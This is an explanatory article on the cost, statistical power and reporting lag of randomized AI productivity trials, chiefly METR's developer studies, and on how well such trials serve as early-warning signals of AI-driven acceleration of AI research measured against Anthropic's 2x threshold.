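# Cost, statistical power and lag of randomized trials as warning signals of AI R&amp;D acceleration

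## What a productivity trial measures

A randomized productivity trial measures how AI affects the speed at which people work. Researchers randomly give some people, or some of their tasks, access to an AI tool, withhold it from the rest, and compare the results. Some trials compare a newer AI model with an older one instead. Many early trials measured how much coding assistants helped programmers. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates the most advanced AI models, had a further reason to run one. When recruiting developers for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) told them that METR wanted to know when models might greatly speed up AI research itself, because better models would then help to produce better models in a feedback loop.

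AI R&D acceleration is the increase in the pace of AI research and development caused by using AI in that work. It excludes speedups from other causes, such as buying more chips or hiring more people.

In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave the case for watching the pace of AI progress. He wrote that this pace determines how quickly the risks from advanced models grow, and that outsiders have trouble seeing it because most of the research happens inside the leading companies. Anthropic has also said that slowing the technology would probably be good if it were possible, to "give ourselves more time to deal with its immense implications". The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes that line with approval. Early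 warning is an easier way to get some of that time than slowing development.

A warning signal is a measurement that people watch because a change in it would give them reason to act. Here, it has to change with AI R&D acceleration and not with other things, such as how verbose a programmer's code is. It has to change early enough for the people in charge to act before acceleration passes the level they are worried about. It must also rarely give false alarms, which can lead a company to pause a training run needlessly and make people take the next alarm less seriously. An alarm set at an estimated 1.3x gives more notice than one set at 1.8x, but noise will trigger it more often. A more precise estimate helps give earlier warning with fewer false alarms.

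### The 2x yardstick

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, commits to evaluating its models against thresholds for catastrophic risk. One of these concerns dramatic acceleration attributable to AI, defined as research sustained at twice the pace it would have without AI. A single fast quarter would therefore not count, nor would gains from chips or staff.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, places the model below the company's threshold for the automation of AI R&D. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) updated that threshold in August. At that point, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company held that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. METR, which had access to a private version of the report, was less sure. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D"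 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate of the speedup just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators.

A company and its outside reviewer looked at much the same internal data and disagreed about whether the company had crossed the threshold. They disagreed partly because the evidence came mostly from comparing one period with another and from asking staff.

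The comparison of periods is the stronger of the two. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers who had spent about eleven weeks with the company's data judged that it was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its earlier rate. thezvi quotes the details in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, had grown at 1.9 times the previous rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Given their other uncertainties, the researchers said a true figure of 1.3x or 3x would not surprise them. Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

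That shows a change in pace but not its cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and that it attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a great deal of uncertainty. Taken literally, 80% of a doubling leaves AI responsible for about 1.8x, which is below the yardstick. But the yardstick compares with no AI at all, and researchers already had some help from AI during METR's baseline period, March 2024 to October 2025, so the figure should be higher by an unknown amount. Both corrections rest on judgement. Other causes are a real concern, because Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability metrics and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.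 A new way of training models can speed up measured progress whether or not AI helped with the research.

The staff's own estimates were much higher. In informal polls and interviews, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive on average, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with an older model, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, Infobae notes, because people had put little effort into them and because one person's gain does not translate into an equal gain for the company. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and had cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. The best-known piece of that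 research is the trial of early 2025.

### What the random draw adds

Uplift is the effect of AI access on human performance, compared with a stated alternative such as doing the same work without AI. For a single task, it is the difference between the time the task would take with AI and the time it would take without. Nobody can observe both times, because a developer can fix a given bug only once.

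Researchers therefore compare different tasks, and the result depends on how they decide which tasks are done with AI. Suppose a programmer gives the quick, dull jobs to an AI and does the awkward ones by hand. Her AI jobs will finish sooner even if the AI contributes nothing. The difference in completion time combines the AI's effect with the difference the two groups of tasks would have shown anyway. Recording more tasks sorted this way doesn't separate the two, because the bias is the same with a thousand tasks as with ten.

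If researchers randomly assign tasks to be done with or without AI, pre-existing differences between the two groups of tasks average out to zero, because the assignment doesn't depend on what a task is like. One group may still get more hard tasks by chance, but this imbalance shrinks as the number of tasks grows, and statisticians can calculate how large it is likely to be. A before-and-after comparison has no such guarantee, because many other things change over time. A survey collects people's opinions about a counterfactual they never saw, without comparing two groups of tasks.

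A trial can randomize people or tasks. If it randomizes people, some work with AI throughout and the rest, the control group, work without it. This suits a trial in which everyone does the same exercise, because anyone who repeated the exercise would already know it. In a study by Peng and colleagues, which Becker and colleagues discuss, developers wrote a very basic web server. But people vary a great deal in speed, so in a small trial two or three unusually quick participants in one group can hide a real effect or make one appear where there is none.

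When a trial randomly assigns tasks, rather than people, to be done with or without AI, each developer works in both conditions. Differences in speed between developers then largely cancel out, so the trial needs far fewer people. The drawback is that work in one condition can affect work in the other. Developers who can choose the order of their tasks might save the ones without AI for when they feel freshest, and months of relying on AI might weaken their unaided skills. Some ways of working also don't fit this design. Domenic, a developer who took part in METR's trial and later wrote about it, thinks the best hope for large gains is running many AI agents in parallel, and he points out that the trial could not have measured this because participants worked on one task at a time.

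### METR's trial of early 2025

Becker and colleagues assigned tasks. They looked for experienced programmers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. METR picked about 20 of the 51 who filled in a form. Several dropped out early, leaving 16, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects were about ten years old and averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the programmers $150 an hour. It decided against a bonus for each finished task because that might tempt people to split their work into small pieces or lower their standards.

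Each developer first listed real tasks on the project, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and split up any likely to take more than two hours. The developer then forecast how long each task would take with AI allowed and without it. After that, a simulated fair coin flip decided whether AI was allowed. METR assigned 25 early tasks differently, but leaving them out hardly changes the result. Because the tasks were defined before the coin flip, using AI could not improve the score by changing what counted as a task. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or submitted changes, both of which can rise without anyone getting more done.

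On AI-allowed tasks, the developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were near the frontier at the time. On AI-disallowed tasks, they could use a search engine but not generative AI. They usually recorded their screens. After finishing a task, they submitted the change for review by another developer, made any corrections and reported how long they had spent before and after the review. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with AI disallowed, which took about two hours each.

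The trial compares tasks where AI is allowed with tasks where it is forbidden. In the recordings that METR's staff labeled, developers used no AI on about 16% of the tasks where it was allowed. The times for those tasks rightly still count in the AI-allowed group, because moving them to the other group would let developers' choices affect which tasks are in each group, which randomization is meant to prevent.

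### The regression

To turn the recorded times into an estimate, Becker and colleagues fitted this equation:

log(Tᵢ) = α + β·AIᵢ + δ·log(Fᵢ) + εᵢ

T is the time task i took. AI is 1 if the draw allowed AI on that task and 0 otherwise. F is the developer's forecast, made before the draw, of how long the task would take without AI. ε is everything else that affected how long the task took. β is the number of interest.

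The model uses logarithms because people finish tasks early or late in proportion to the tasks' length. An increase from 30 minutes to 45 and an increase from two hours to three are both 50%, so they count equally on a log scale. In plain minutes, the second would count four times as much, and a few very long tasks would dominate the average. The log scale also makes β easy to interpret, because e^β − 1 is the proportional change in time due to AI. For the main finding, β is about 0.174, which corresponds to a 19% increase in time.

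The random draw alone would give an unbiased estimate of β. The equation includes the forecast to reduce noise, because tasks differ in difficulty far more than AI changes the time any of them takes. The developers' forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, enough to account for just over a third of the variation. Controlling for the forecasts therefore makes the estimate of β more precise.

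Random assignment happened to give the AI group slightly harder tasks. Developers had forecast that these would take 116 minutes on average without AI, compared with 106 for the others. A gap of that size can easily arise by chance, but adjusting for it changed the result considerably. The AI tasks took 34% longer in a plain comparison of average times, and 19% longer in the regression. Dividing the ratio of the times (1.34) by the ratio of the forecasts (1.09) gives about 1.22, which accounts for most of the reduction.

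The forecast can adjust for task difficulty only because it was made before the draw. If developers had rated a task's difficulty after working on it, a bad afternoon with the AI might have led them to call the task hard, and the equation would then have attributed the delay to difficulty rather than to the AI. The last step, converting β to a percentage, also requires the assumption, stated in the paper, that the leftover scatter ε is unrelated to the draw. If AI made some tasks trivial and turned others into long detours, the average effect on the log scale could differ from the average effect in hours. The paper's checks showed no sign of this problem, and four other ways of estimating the effect also showed a slowdown.

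### The result, and how to convert it

The developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, so it only just excludes no effect.

Before they began, the same developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%. METR also asked 34 economics experts and 54 machine learning experts to predict the outcome, and they expected cuts of 39% and 38% respectively.

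Warnings about acceleration usually use multiples, so it helps to convert a change in task time into a speedup factor, which is the time needed without AI divided by the time needed with it. If S is the fractional change in time, the factor is 1/(1 + S). A 19% increase in time gives 1/1.19, or 0.84x, which is a slowdown because it is below 1. A 24% decrease gives 1/0.76, or 1.32x.

| | Change in time | Speedup factor |
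|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 1.64x |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 1.61x |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 1.32x |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% | 1.25x |
| Measured | +19% | 0.84x |
| Measured, 95% interval | +2% to +39% | 0.98x to 0.72x |
| Twice as fast, for comparison | −50% | 2x |

The speedup factors for the forecasts are approximate, because the reciprocal of an average is not the average of the reciprocals. A "50% speedup" may mean that a task takes half the time, which is 2x, or that 50% more work gets done per hour, which is 1.5x, so it helps to check which scale a paper uses. Large speedups are hard to tell apart as percentage cuts in time, since 10x is a cut of 90% and 12x is a cut of just under 92%.

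### Why it felt faster

The developers were wrong about the direction of the effect, and weeks of using the tools barely changed their minds. This has probably influenced how people read later surveys more than the slowdown itself has. The developers believed their speedup factor was 1.25x, but METR measured 0.84x, so they overstated it by about half. That ratio is not useful as a general discount because it comes from 16 people using early 2025 tools, and nothing suggests that dividing Anthropic's 12x by 1.5 would give the right answer. But it does show that the error in a self-report can be larger than the effect, even when the person reporting is experienced and has just done the work.

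The participants knew which tasks would be long. They also had some idea of where AI would help, since it did not slow them down on roughly the third of tasks for which they had forecast the largest gains. But they misjudged the overall level of AI's effect on their speed.

Domenic's account suggests how this happens. He maintains jsdom, a web browser engine written in JavaScript, and contributed 19 tasks over about a month of weekends. He writes that getting the AI to do repetitive work with as little help as possible became a game, and was more fun than writing similar code by hand. On the tasks without AI, he just sat down and coded. He saw how much time the AI's mistakes had taken only when he went back through his notes. He had also wondered whether METR was unlucky in how tasks were randomly assigned, since one AI-allowed task that he had expected to take 30 minutes took over four hours.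 A bug fix without AI took six minutes when he had expected 20. He concluded that you can't learn much from any single task, which is the reason for averaging over 246 of them.

Nate Rush, who co-authored the trial, told Davison in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the team's work does not fully explain the gap. One clue is that 69% of the developers kept using Cursor after the trial. Perhaps some of them were trading speed for ease, though their own accounts of this are mixed.

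### What the authors tested

Because a surprising result can come from a flaw in the experiment, Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed. The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they kept using it even when it slowed them down. They knew their own code very well, which left less for an assistant to add. The projects were large and complicated. The AI was unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions in Cursor and spent about 9% of their time on AI-allowed tasks checking and cleaning up its output. It also lacked the unwritten knowledge of a long-standing maintainer, such as which odd line of code supports an old version.

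The researchers found evidence against six other possible explanations for the slowdown, several of which would have been serious problems. Staff found AI use in only 3 of the 54 recordings where it was off limits, which suggests that cheating was rare. The slowdown is 25% when calculated from the length of the recordings and 24% from the reported times on the same tasks, so misreported hours are unlikely to explain it. Abandoning hard tasks that had to be done without AI would make AI look slow by comparison, but developers who finished all their tasks still show a slowdown of 21%. About 12% of the tasks had no recorded time for corrections after review, so the researchers filled in an average. Even implausibly lopsided guesses for those times kept the estimated slowdown between 14% and 23%.

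The other ten remain open, including whether developers used AI more than they normally would because they were in a study about AI. The trial was too small to settle such questions by comparing subgroups, and the paper warns against relying on any one comparison. For example, the only developer recorded as having more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor was about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that skilled users might benefit. After publication, a second developer said he had misreported his experience and belonged in the same group. He had been slower with AI, and adding his tasks reduced the group's gain to roughly zero.

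These checks make it hard to dismiss the slowdown as an artifact of the design, but they don't show that it extends to other people or other work. METR does not claim that AI fails to speed up most software developers or people in other fields, or that the same developers would be slowed by later models or by better ways of using the models they had. A newcomer to a small, new project might well have gained a lot. Time is also only one side of productivity, as Rush told Davison. The sample may also underrepresent programmers who depend on AI, since they have reason to avoid a study that takes it away on half their tasks. In METR's second trial this problem became severe enough that METR called its data "only very weak evidence" on how much the speedup had grown, in a passage that Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes.

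The trial's largest limitation as a signal of AI R&D acceleration is that its tasks differ from AI research. When METR chose projects, it listed relevance to AI development as desirable but not required. The tasks were programming jobs of about two hours, among the smaller ones the developers normally do, and they excluded code review and design discussions. A research group also has to decide which experiments to run and wait for them to finish. Even a perfect measurement of the coding speedup would not give the speedup for AI research as a whole, which is what Anthropic's yardstick refers to.

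## How large an effect a small trial can detect

No trial measures even the coding speedup exactly. In METR's early 2025 trial, randomly assigning the same tasks again would have produced a somewhat different estimate. The standard error is the typical distance, due to chance, between an estimate and the true value. It limits how small a speedup a trial can detect, and therefore how early in an acceleration the trial could provide a warning.

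By convention, researchers say that a trial has detected an effect if the 95% confidence interval excludes zero. This happens in 5% of trials even when AI has no effect, so researchers call this threshold the 5% significance level. Statistical power is the probability that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a trial would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%.

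### From a confidence interval to a minimum detectable effect

To count as a detection at the 5% level, an estimate has to lie at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect is exactly that large, the estimate falls short half the time, so the power is 50%. Estimates fall more than 0.84 standard errors short of the truth 20% of the time. A true effect that is 0.84 standard errors beyond the cutoff therefore gives a power of 80%:

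minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error ≈ 2.8 × standard error

METR's estimates are on a log scale, so raising e to the power of the result gives a speedup factor.

The smallest effect the trial could reliably detect can be calculated from the published intervals. Becker and colleagues added and subtracted 1.96 standard errors on the log scale, then converted the two ends to percentages. For the interval from +2% to +39%, the logarithms of 1.02 and 1.39 are 0.020 and 0.329. Dividing their difference, 0.309, by 3.92 (twice 1.96) gives a standard error of 0.079. Multiplying that by 2.8 gives 0.221, or a speedup factor of 1.25x. If the participants' forecast of 1.32x had been right, the trial would have detected the speedup about 94% of the time.

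In August 2025, METR started a second trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports separate results for the 10 developers who returned from the first trial and the 47 new recruits. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero.

| | Change in time, 95% interval | Standard error (log scale) | Minimum detectable speedup |
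|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +2% to +39% | 0.079 | 1.25x |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −38% to +9% | 0.144 | 1.5x |
| Second trial, 47 new recruits | −15% to +9% | 0.063 | 1.2x |

The lack of a clear result for the returning developers is weak evidence about whether AI helped them. If AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, a trial with that standard error would have failed to detect the speedup about two-thirds of the time.

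These figures assume that the estimates are normally distributed on the log scale, that METR calculated the intervals the same way in both trials, and that chance is the only source of error. The last assumption is false for the second trial, where some developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

### How many tasks each question takes

The standard error falls with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many. Scaling from the 246 tasks of the first trial, the number needed for 80% power at the 5% level is

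n ≈ 246 × (0.221 / log R)² ≈ 12 / (log R)²

where R is the speedup factor to detect, or the ratio between two speedup factors that the trial has to tell apart.

| What the trial has to establish | R | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| That AI has an effect, if it doubles speed | 2 | 25 |
| That AI has an effect, if the true factor is 1.5x | 1.5 | 73 |
| That the factor is above 1.5x, if it is really 2x | 1.33 | 145 |
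| That AI has an effect, if the true factor is 1.25x | 1.25 | 242 |
| That the factor is above 1.8x, if it is really 2x | 1.11 | 1,080 |
| That AI has an effect, if the true factor is 1.1x | 1.1 | 1,300 |

A small trial can therefore confirm a large acceleration but will usually miss its early stages. With 25 tasks, the chance of detecting a true speedup is about 15% at 1.25x and below 40% at 1.5x. Detection becomes reliable only once developers are working at twice their unaided speed. With 246 tasks, the chance is 23% at 1.1x and 81% at 1.25x.

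The numbers are this large because it is hard to predict how long a programming task will take. A standard error of 0.079 from 246 tasks implies that completion times, after adjusting for the forecasts, have a standard deviation of about 0.62 on the log scale. A task expected to take two hours will often take just over one hour or nearly four. Without the forecasts, METR would have needed roughly 380 tasks for the same precision.

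If AI speeds up work by a factor near 2x, it is easy to show that there is some speedup, but Anthropic's threshold requires showing whether the factor is above or below 2x. A productivity trial would need more than 50,000 tasks to distinguish METR's figure of 1.97x from 2x. Nobody would run a trial that large, and a company that close to its threshold would do better to decide in advance how to treat an estimate whose uncertainty interval includes the threshold.

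All of these sample sizes assume that the scatter stays the same as AI improves and that each task is independent evidence. The second assumption is especially doubtful at the top of the table, because two developers could finish 25 tasks between them in a week or two, and the result would then describe only those two people.

### Why a change is harder to detect than an effect

People who watch for acceleration mostly want to know whether AI's effect has grown since the last trial. Measuring that growth means subtracting the earlier estimate from the later one, so the result includes the errors in both. If the two estimates are independent, the standard error of the change is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors.

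Comparing two trials exactly like METR's first makes the standard error 1.41 times as large as in a single trial, which raises the minimum detectable change in the speedup factor to 1.37x. Detecting a change of 1.25x would take about 480 tasks per trial, or 970 altogether, four times as many as detecting an effect of that size in a single trial. Even if AI's effect did not change, chance alone would make one in twenty pairs of trials like METR's first differ by 1.24x or more, which could be mistaken for a real trend.

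The 16 developers in METR's first trial were 19% slower with AI, and the 10 who returned for the second were 18% faster, which is a change of 1.45x in the speedup factor. The standard error of that change is 0.164 on a log scale, so the 95% interval runs from 1.05x to 2x. The change is barely detectable, even though the speedup in the second trial is not, because the starting point was a slowdown. But the 10 who returned may already have differed from the other six in early 2025, and the bias from withheld tasks affects only the second trial. Comparing the same people in both trials would help with the first problem and would also cancel some of the error from individual differences.

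Trends within a single trial are even harder to detect. When Becker and colleagues split their results by the month work on each task began, January and May had so few tasks that the confidence intervals extended to a slowdown of around 1,800%.

The same arithmetic applies to any comparison of effects, such as whether AI helps more with research code than with ordinary software. If a trial is split into two equal halves, each half's estimate has twice the variance of the full trial's estimate, and the difference between the halves has four times the variance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a workshop paper, therefore advises using about four times the sample to test whether an effect differs between groups.

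### Developers are not interchangeable

Tasks done by the same person resemble each other. Statisticians call this clustering, and it means that a hundred tasks from one developer are worth less than a hundred tasks from a hundred developers. Assigning tasks rather than people cancels out most of a developer's general speed, but AI may also help her more than it helps her colleagues, and that does not cancel. With the tasks spread evenly, the standard error is roughly

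SE² ≈ τ²/J + 4σ²/n

where J is the number of developers, n is the number of tasks, σ is the leftover scatter (0.62 in METR's first trial) and τ is the standard deviation of AI's true effect from one developer to the next. More tasks shrink only the second term.

Suppose τ is 0.2, which means that about two thirds of developers have a speedup factor within a factor of 1.22 of the typical one. With 16 developers, the first term alone gives a standard error of 0.05 and a minimum detectable speedup of 1.15x, even if each developer did thousands of tasks. Detecting 1.1x would take at least 35 developers. The multiplier of 2.8 is also slightly too small for 16 developers, because the spread between them is uncertain, and about 3.0 would be safer.

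Whether the first term belongs in the calculation depends on what the trial is meant to tell us. Becker and colleagues did not draw their developers at random from a larger population, and they assigned AI task by task, so their main interval leaves the term out and describes the effect on those 16 people. They write that clustering by developer is appropriate if the reader is willing to treat the 16 as a random sample of developers. When they tried it, the intervals were similar, though a method that repeatedly redraws first the developers and then their tasks gave somewhat wider ones. A trial used as an early warning should include the term, because most of the developers the warning is about are not in the trial.

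The second trial shows roughly how far the simple scaling overstates precision. Weighting the trial's two groups by their precision gives a combined standard error of 0.058, but scaling from the first trial predicts 0.044 for 800 tasks. The simple scaling would predict an error of 0.058 for about 455 tasks. The developers and projects in the second trial were more varied, which probably explains some of the gap. METR also found that people who ran several AI agents at once had trouble saying how long a task had taken.

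If AI speeds up a few people a great deal before it speeds up everyone else, a trial's average effect will be slow to show it. A reanalysis of the second trial's public data estimated that AI cut task time by about 6% overall, by 12% on tasks where the developers had forecast that AI would save them at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. The largest estimate for any single developer was 25%. These figures are descriptive and have no intervals, and the analyst chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it widened the gap between the two groups of tasks. Estimating each person's speedup separately does not solve the problem. Each developer in the first trial did about 15 tasks, and an estimate from 15 tasks has a minimum detectable speedup of 2.4x.

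METR has considered randomizing by developer, so that each person uses AI for all of their tasks or none. This would stop developers from holding back individual tasks, but METR expects it to have lower power. The loss of power depends on how well the researchers can adjust for differences in speed between people. In the first trial, most of that adjustment came from the developers' forecasts, since slow developers tend to forecast longer times. If a difference between developers of only 0.2 on the log scale remained after the adjustment, a trial with the same 16 people and 246 tasks would have a minimum detectable speedup of 1.43x instead of 1.25x.

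### Why a first detection tends to exaggerate

A trial with low power not only misses real effects but also tends to overestimate the ones it detects. With a standard error of 0.079, an estimate has to reach 1.17x to count as a speedup at the 5% level. If the true factor is 1.1x, the estimate reaches that threshold only when chance pushes it well above the true value. That happens 23% of the time, and the significant estimates average about 1.22x, twice the true effect on a log scale. Statisticians call this overestimation the winner's curse.

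The first alarm from a warning system will therefore probably overstate the acceleration. A repeat trial will tend to give a lower number, and people may conclude that the acceleration has stopped when the first estimate was just too high by chance. Researchers can largely avoid this problem by publishing every estimate with its interval, whether or not it passes a significance test, and combining them all. This won't help if people still pay attention only to the trials that found an effect.

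METR's estimated slowdown is open to the same suspicion. It is 2.2 standard errors from zero, so if AI had no effect, the probability of an estimate at least that far from zero would be about 0.03 (the p-value). True slowdowns of 10% and 30% would both fit the data well.

### What larger trials achieved

The obvious remedy is to recruit more people. Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company did this on a larger scale than any later trial discussed here, giving randomly chosen programmers access to an assistant that suggests code as they type. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combines the three experiments, which included 4,867 developers. Those who used the tool completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 6% to 46%, and the minimum detectable increase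 is about 29%.

So a study of nearly 5,000 people was no more sensitive than METR's study of 16. Although one counts finished tasks and the other times them, the comparison shows that the number of participants is a poor guide to precision. The companies randomized people, who differ enormously in how much they get done in a week, and had to let the developers decide whether to use the tool. If only half of the people offered a tool use it, the average difference between the groups is half as large, and detecting it takes four times the sample. The published version of *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* describes each experiment as noisy and notes that the results varied between companies. Even the Microsoft sample, which Cui and colleagues cut from 1,746 people to 1,521 during data cleaning, was therefore not conclusive on its own.

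*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial from the summer of 2024. Google gave 96 of its engineers the same task, rather than having them do their own work, so that differences between tasks could not add noise. The engineers had to extend ten files so that a made-up product could log its messages. Half could use three AI features, including code completion, and the rest had to switch them off. AI shortened the work by about 21%, a 1.27x speedup, but the researchers call their confidence interval large.

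With 96 people in two equal groups, a trial has 80% power to detect a difference of 0.57 standard deviations. If the engineers' times varied as much as METR's tasks did, that corresponds to a speedup of 1.42x, so a speedup of 1.27x would be hard to detect. The trial also found that people who spend more hours a day coding seemed to gain more from AI. That difference was large but not statistically significant, which is unsurprising because the comparison needs four times the sample. An earlier experiment by Peng and colleagues had almost the same number of participants, 95, but its effect was large enough to detect easily. AI cut the time for a simple exercise by 56%, a speedup of 2.3x.

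In a more recent trial, *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) set a target for power in advance and published how far they missed it. They wanted to know whether code written with AI is easier or harder for the next programmer to extend. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a small web application, with or without AI as they preferred. The paper's much-quoted finding that AI users were 31% faster comes from this phase. In the second phase, which was randomized, other participants received one of those solutions and developed it further without AI. The trial therefore measures a delayed effect of AI on maintenance rather than a direct speedup.

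The team had calculated that the second phase needed 128 people for 80% power to detect a medium effect, conventionally half a standard deviation. Of the 449 people who signed up, only 151 submitted a working solution, 75 of them in the second phase. With 75 people, the power was 57% for a medium effect and 17% for a small one (a fifth of a standard deviation). The median time was 136 minutes for people who inherited AI-assisted code and 173 minutes for the others. The interval for that 37-minute difference runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower.

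Borg and colleagues also ran a Bayesian analysis, which combines the data with a prior belief about the effect. The chance that code from a habitual AI user was faster to extend was 76% with a neutral prior and about 38% with a prior that was pessimistic about AI. Such a large difference means the data contain little information about the effect.

The trial lost precision to problems that any remote study of professionals is likely to face. Nearly half of the participants did not finish in one sitting, which made the recorded times useless for many of them, and the team had to ask afterwards for estimates to the nearest half hour. Some inherited solutions went to two, three or four people, so those people's results were not fully independent. METR's first trial got a more precise result from far fewer people, mainly because each person did many tasks, some under each condition, with a forecast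 for every task.

### Which significance level suits an alarm

The 5% level is a convention. For new claims about the effects of AI, *Principles and Guidelines* recommends requiring a p-value below 0.005, because the field is young, researchers have many choices in how to analyze their data, and an early false positive can set a precedent. METR's slowdown would not meet that threshold. The 26% increase at the three companies, which has a p-value of about 0.01, would not meet it either, although *Principles and Guidelines* allows a looser standard for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people in each group.

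The stricter level raises the cutoff from 1.96 standard errors to 2.81, so the multiplier in the formula goes from 2.8 to 3.65. Because the sample size grows with the square of the multiplier, a trial needs 70% more tasks to keep the same power. This increase hardly matters for a true factor of 2x, which needs 42 tasks instead of 25, but a factor of 1.1x needs about 2,250 instead of 1,300. The increase is therefore largest early in an acceleration, when the effect is still small and a warning would be most useful.

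The paper also suggests planning for effects of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when there is no better estimate. A trial that randomizes people and does not adjust for their earlier speed would then need roughly 330 to 590 participants, compared with 200 to 350 at the 5% level.

A statistical rule that suits scientific claims may not suit an alarm. In science, publishing a false finding does harm that takes years to undo, while a true finding that is overlooked is usually discovered later by somebody else. With AI R&D acceleration, overlooking a real speedup may do more harm than a false alarm. The table shows how a trial with METR's original precision would perform at detecting a 1.25x speedup under three rules. The last rule accepts a 20% chance of a false alarm and ignores slowdowns.

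| Rule | Alarm sounds at an estimate of | False alarms if AI has no effect | Misses if the true factor is 1.25x |
|---|---|---|---|
| p < 0.005 | 1.25x | 0.25% | 49% |
| p < 0.05 | 1.17x | 2.5% | 19% |
| One-sided, 20% | 1.07x | 20% | 2% |

The strictest rule misses about half of the accelerations it is meant to catch. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and acceleration is as likely as not, the strictest rule's expected loss is 11 times that of the loosest rule. The 5% level's expected loss is between four and five times that of the loosest rule. But this ranking depends on how likely acceleration was before the trial. If the chance is only one in twenty at the time of each trial, there are far more opportunities for false alarms, and the 5% level has the lowest expected loss of the three.

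Repeating a trial raises the chance of a false alarm. A laboratory that ran one every quarter under the loosest rule would have a 59% chance of at least one false alarm in a year with no real effect. The chance would be 10% under the 5% rule and 1% under the strictest rule.

It therefore makes sense to choose the significance level based on the response the alarm triggers. If the response is to pause a training run, a company will want strong evidence. If the response is only to look more closely, a looser threshold is acceptable. *Principles and Guidelines* allows this, since it treats p-values as a continuous measure of evidence and accepts a less strict threshold for direct replications. A trial repeated every quarter would roughly be a direct replication.

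Suppose the laboratory uses the loosest rule, runs a second trial of the same size whenever the first raises an alarm, and acts only if both do. The chance of a false alarm falls from 20% to 4%, while the chance of missing a true speedup of 1.25x rises only from 2% to about 5%. The laboratory pays for the second trial only one time in five when AI has no effect, but it has to wait for the second result before acting on a real acceleration.

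## How far results lag behind model releases

A trial takes months, and AI companies keep releasing models in the meantime. The lag is the time from the release of the tested model to the publication of the result. If the lag is long, even a precise result applies to a model many people have stopped using.

### Where the time goes

The most detailed account of these delays comes from biology. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions about troubleshooting experiments in their own specialties. It was unclear whether such a model would let beginners do laboratory work they otherwise could not. Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning 153 novices to work either with access to AI models or with only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted basic laboratory tasks like those needed to reconstruct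 a virus from its genetic sequence. AI showed signs of helping with individual steps, but it had no significant effect on the chance of completing all three core tasks.

Luca Righetti, who worked on the trial, writes in a post for METR that the project took four people over a year. The team had to design and pilot the tasks, get approval from an ethics board and recruit participants. AI companies typically deploy a model a few days to a few weeks after training ends, so they can't fit in a trial like this before release.

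Much of the preparation can be done before a model is released, because it doesn't depend on which model the trial will test. A team that repeats a trial can reuse its tasks and may be able to reuse its ethics approval. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run such trials, and some proposed libraries of tasks shared between research teams. One interviewee suggested testing new tasks on AI agents, which could expose design flaws before any person takes part. Agents may not behave as people do, so this can only supplement a pilot with human participants.

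Researchers can also finish recruiting before the model comes out by keeping a standing panel of participants. Retaining them is difficult, though, and only 10 of the 16 developers in METR's first trial took part in its second. Those who stay may differ from those who leave, and they get more practice with AI with each trial.

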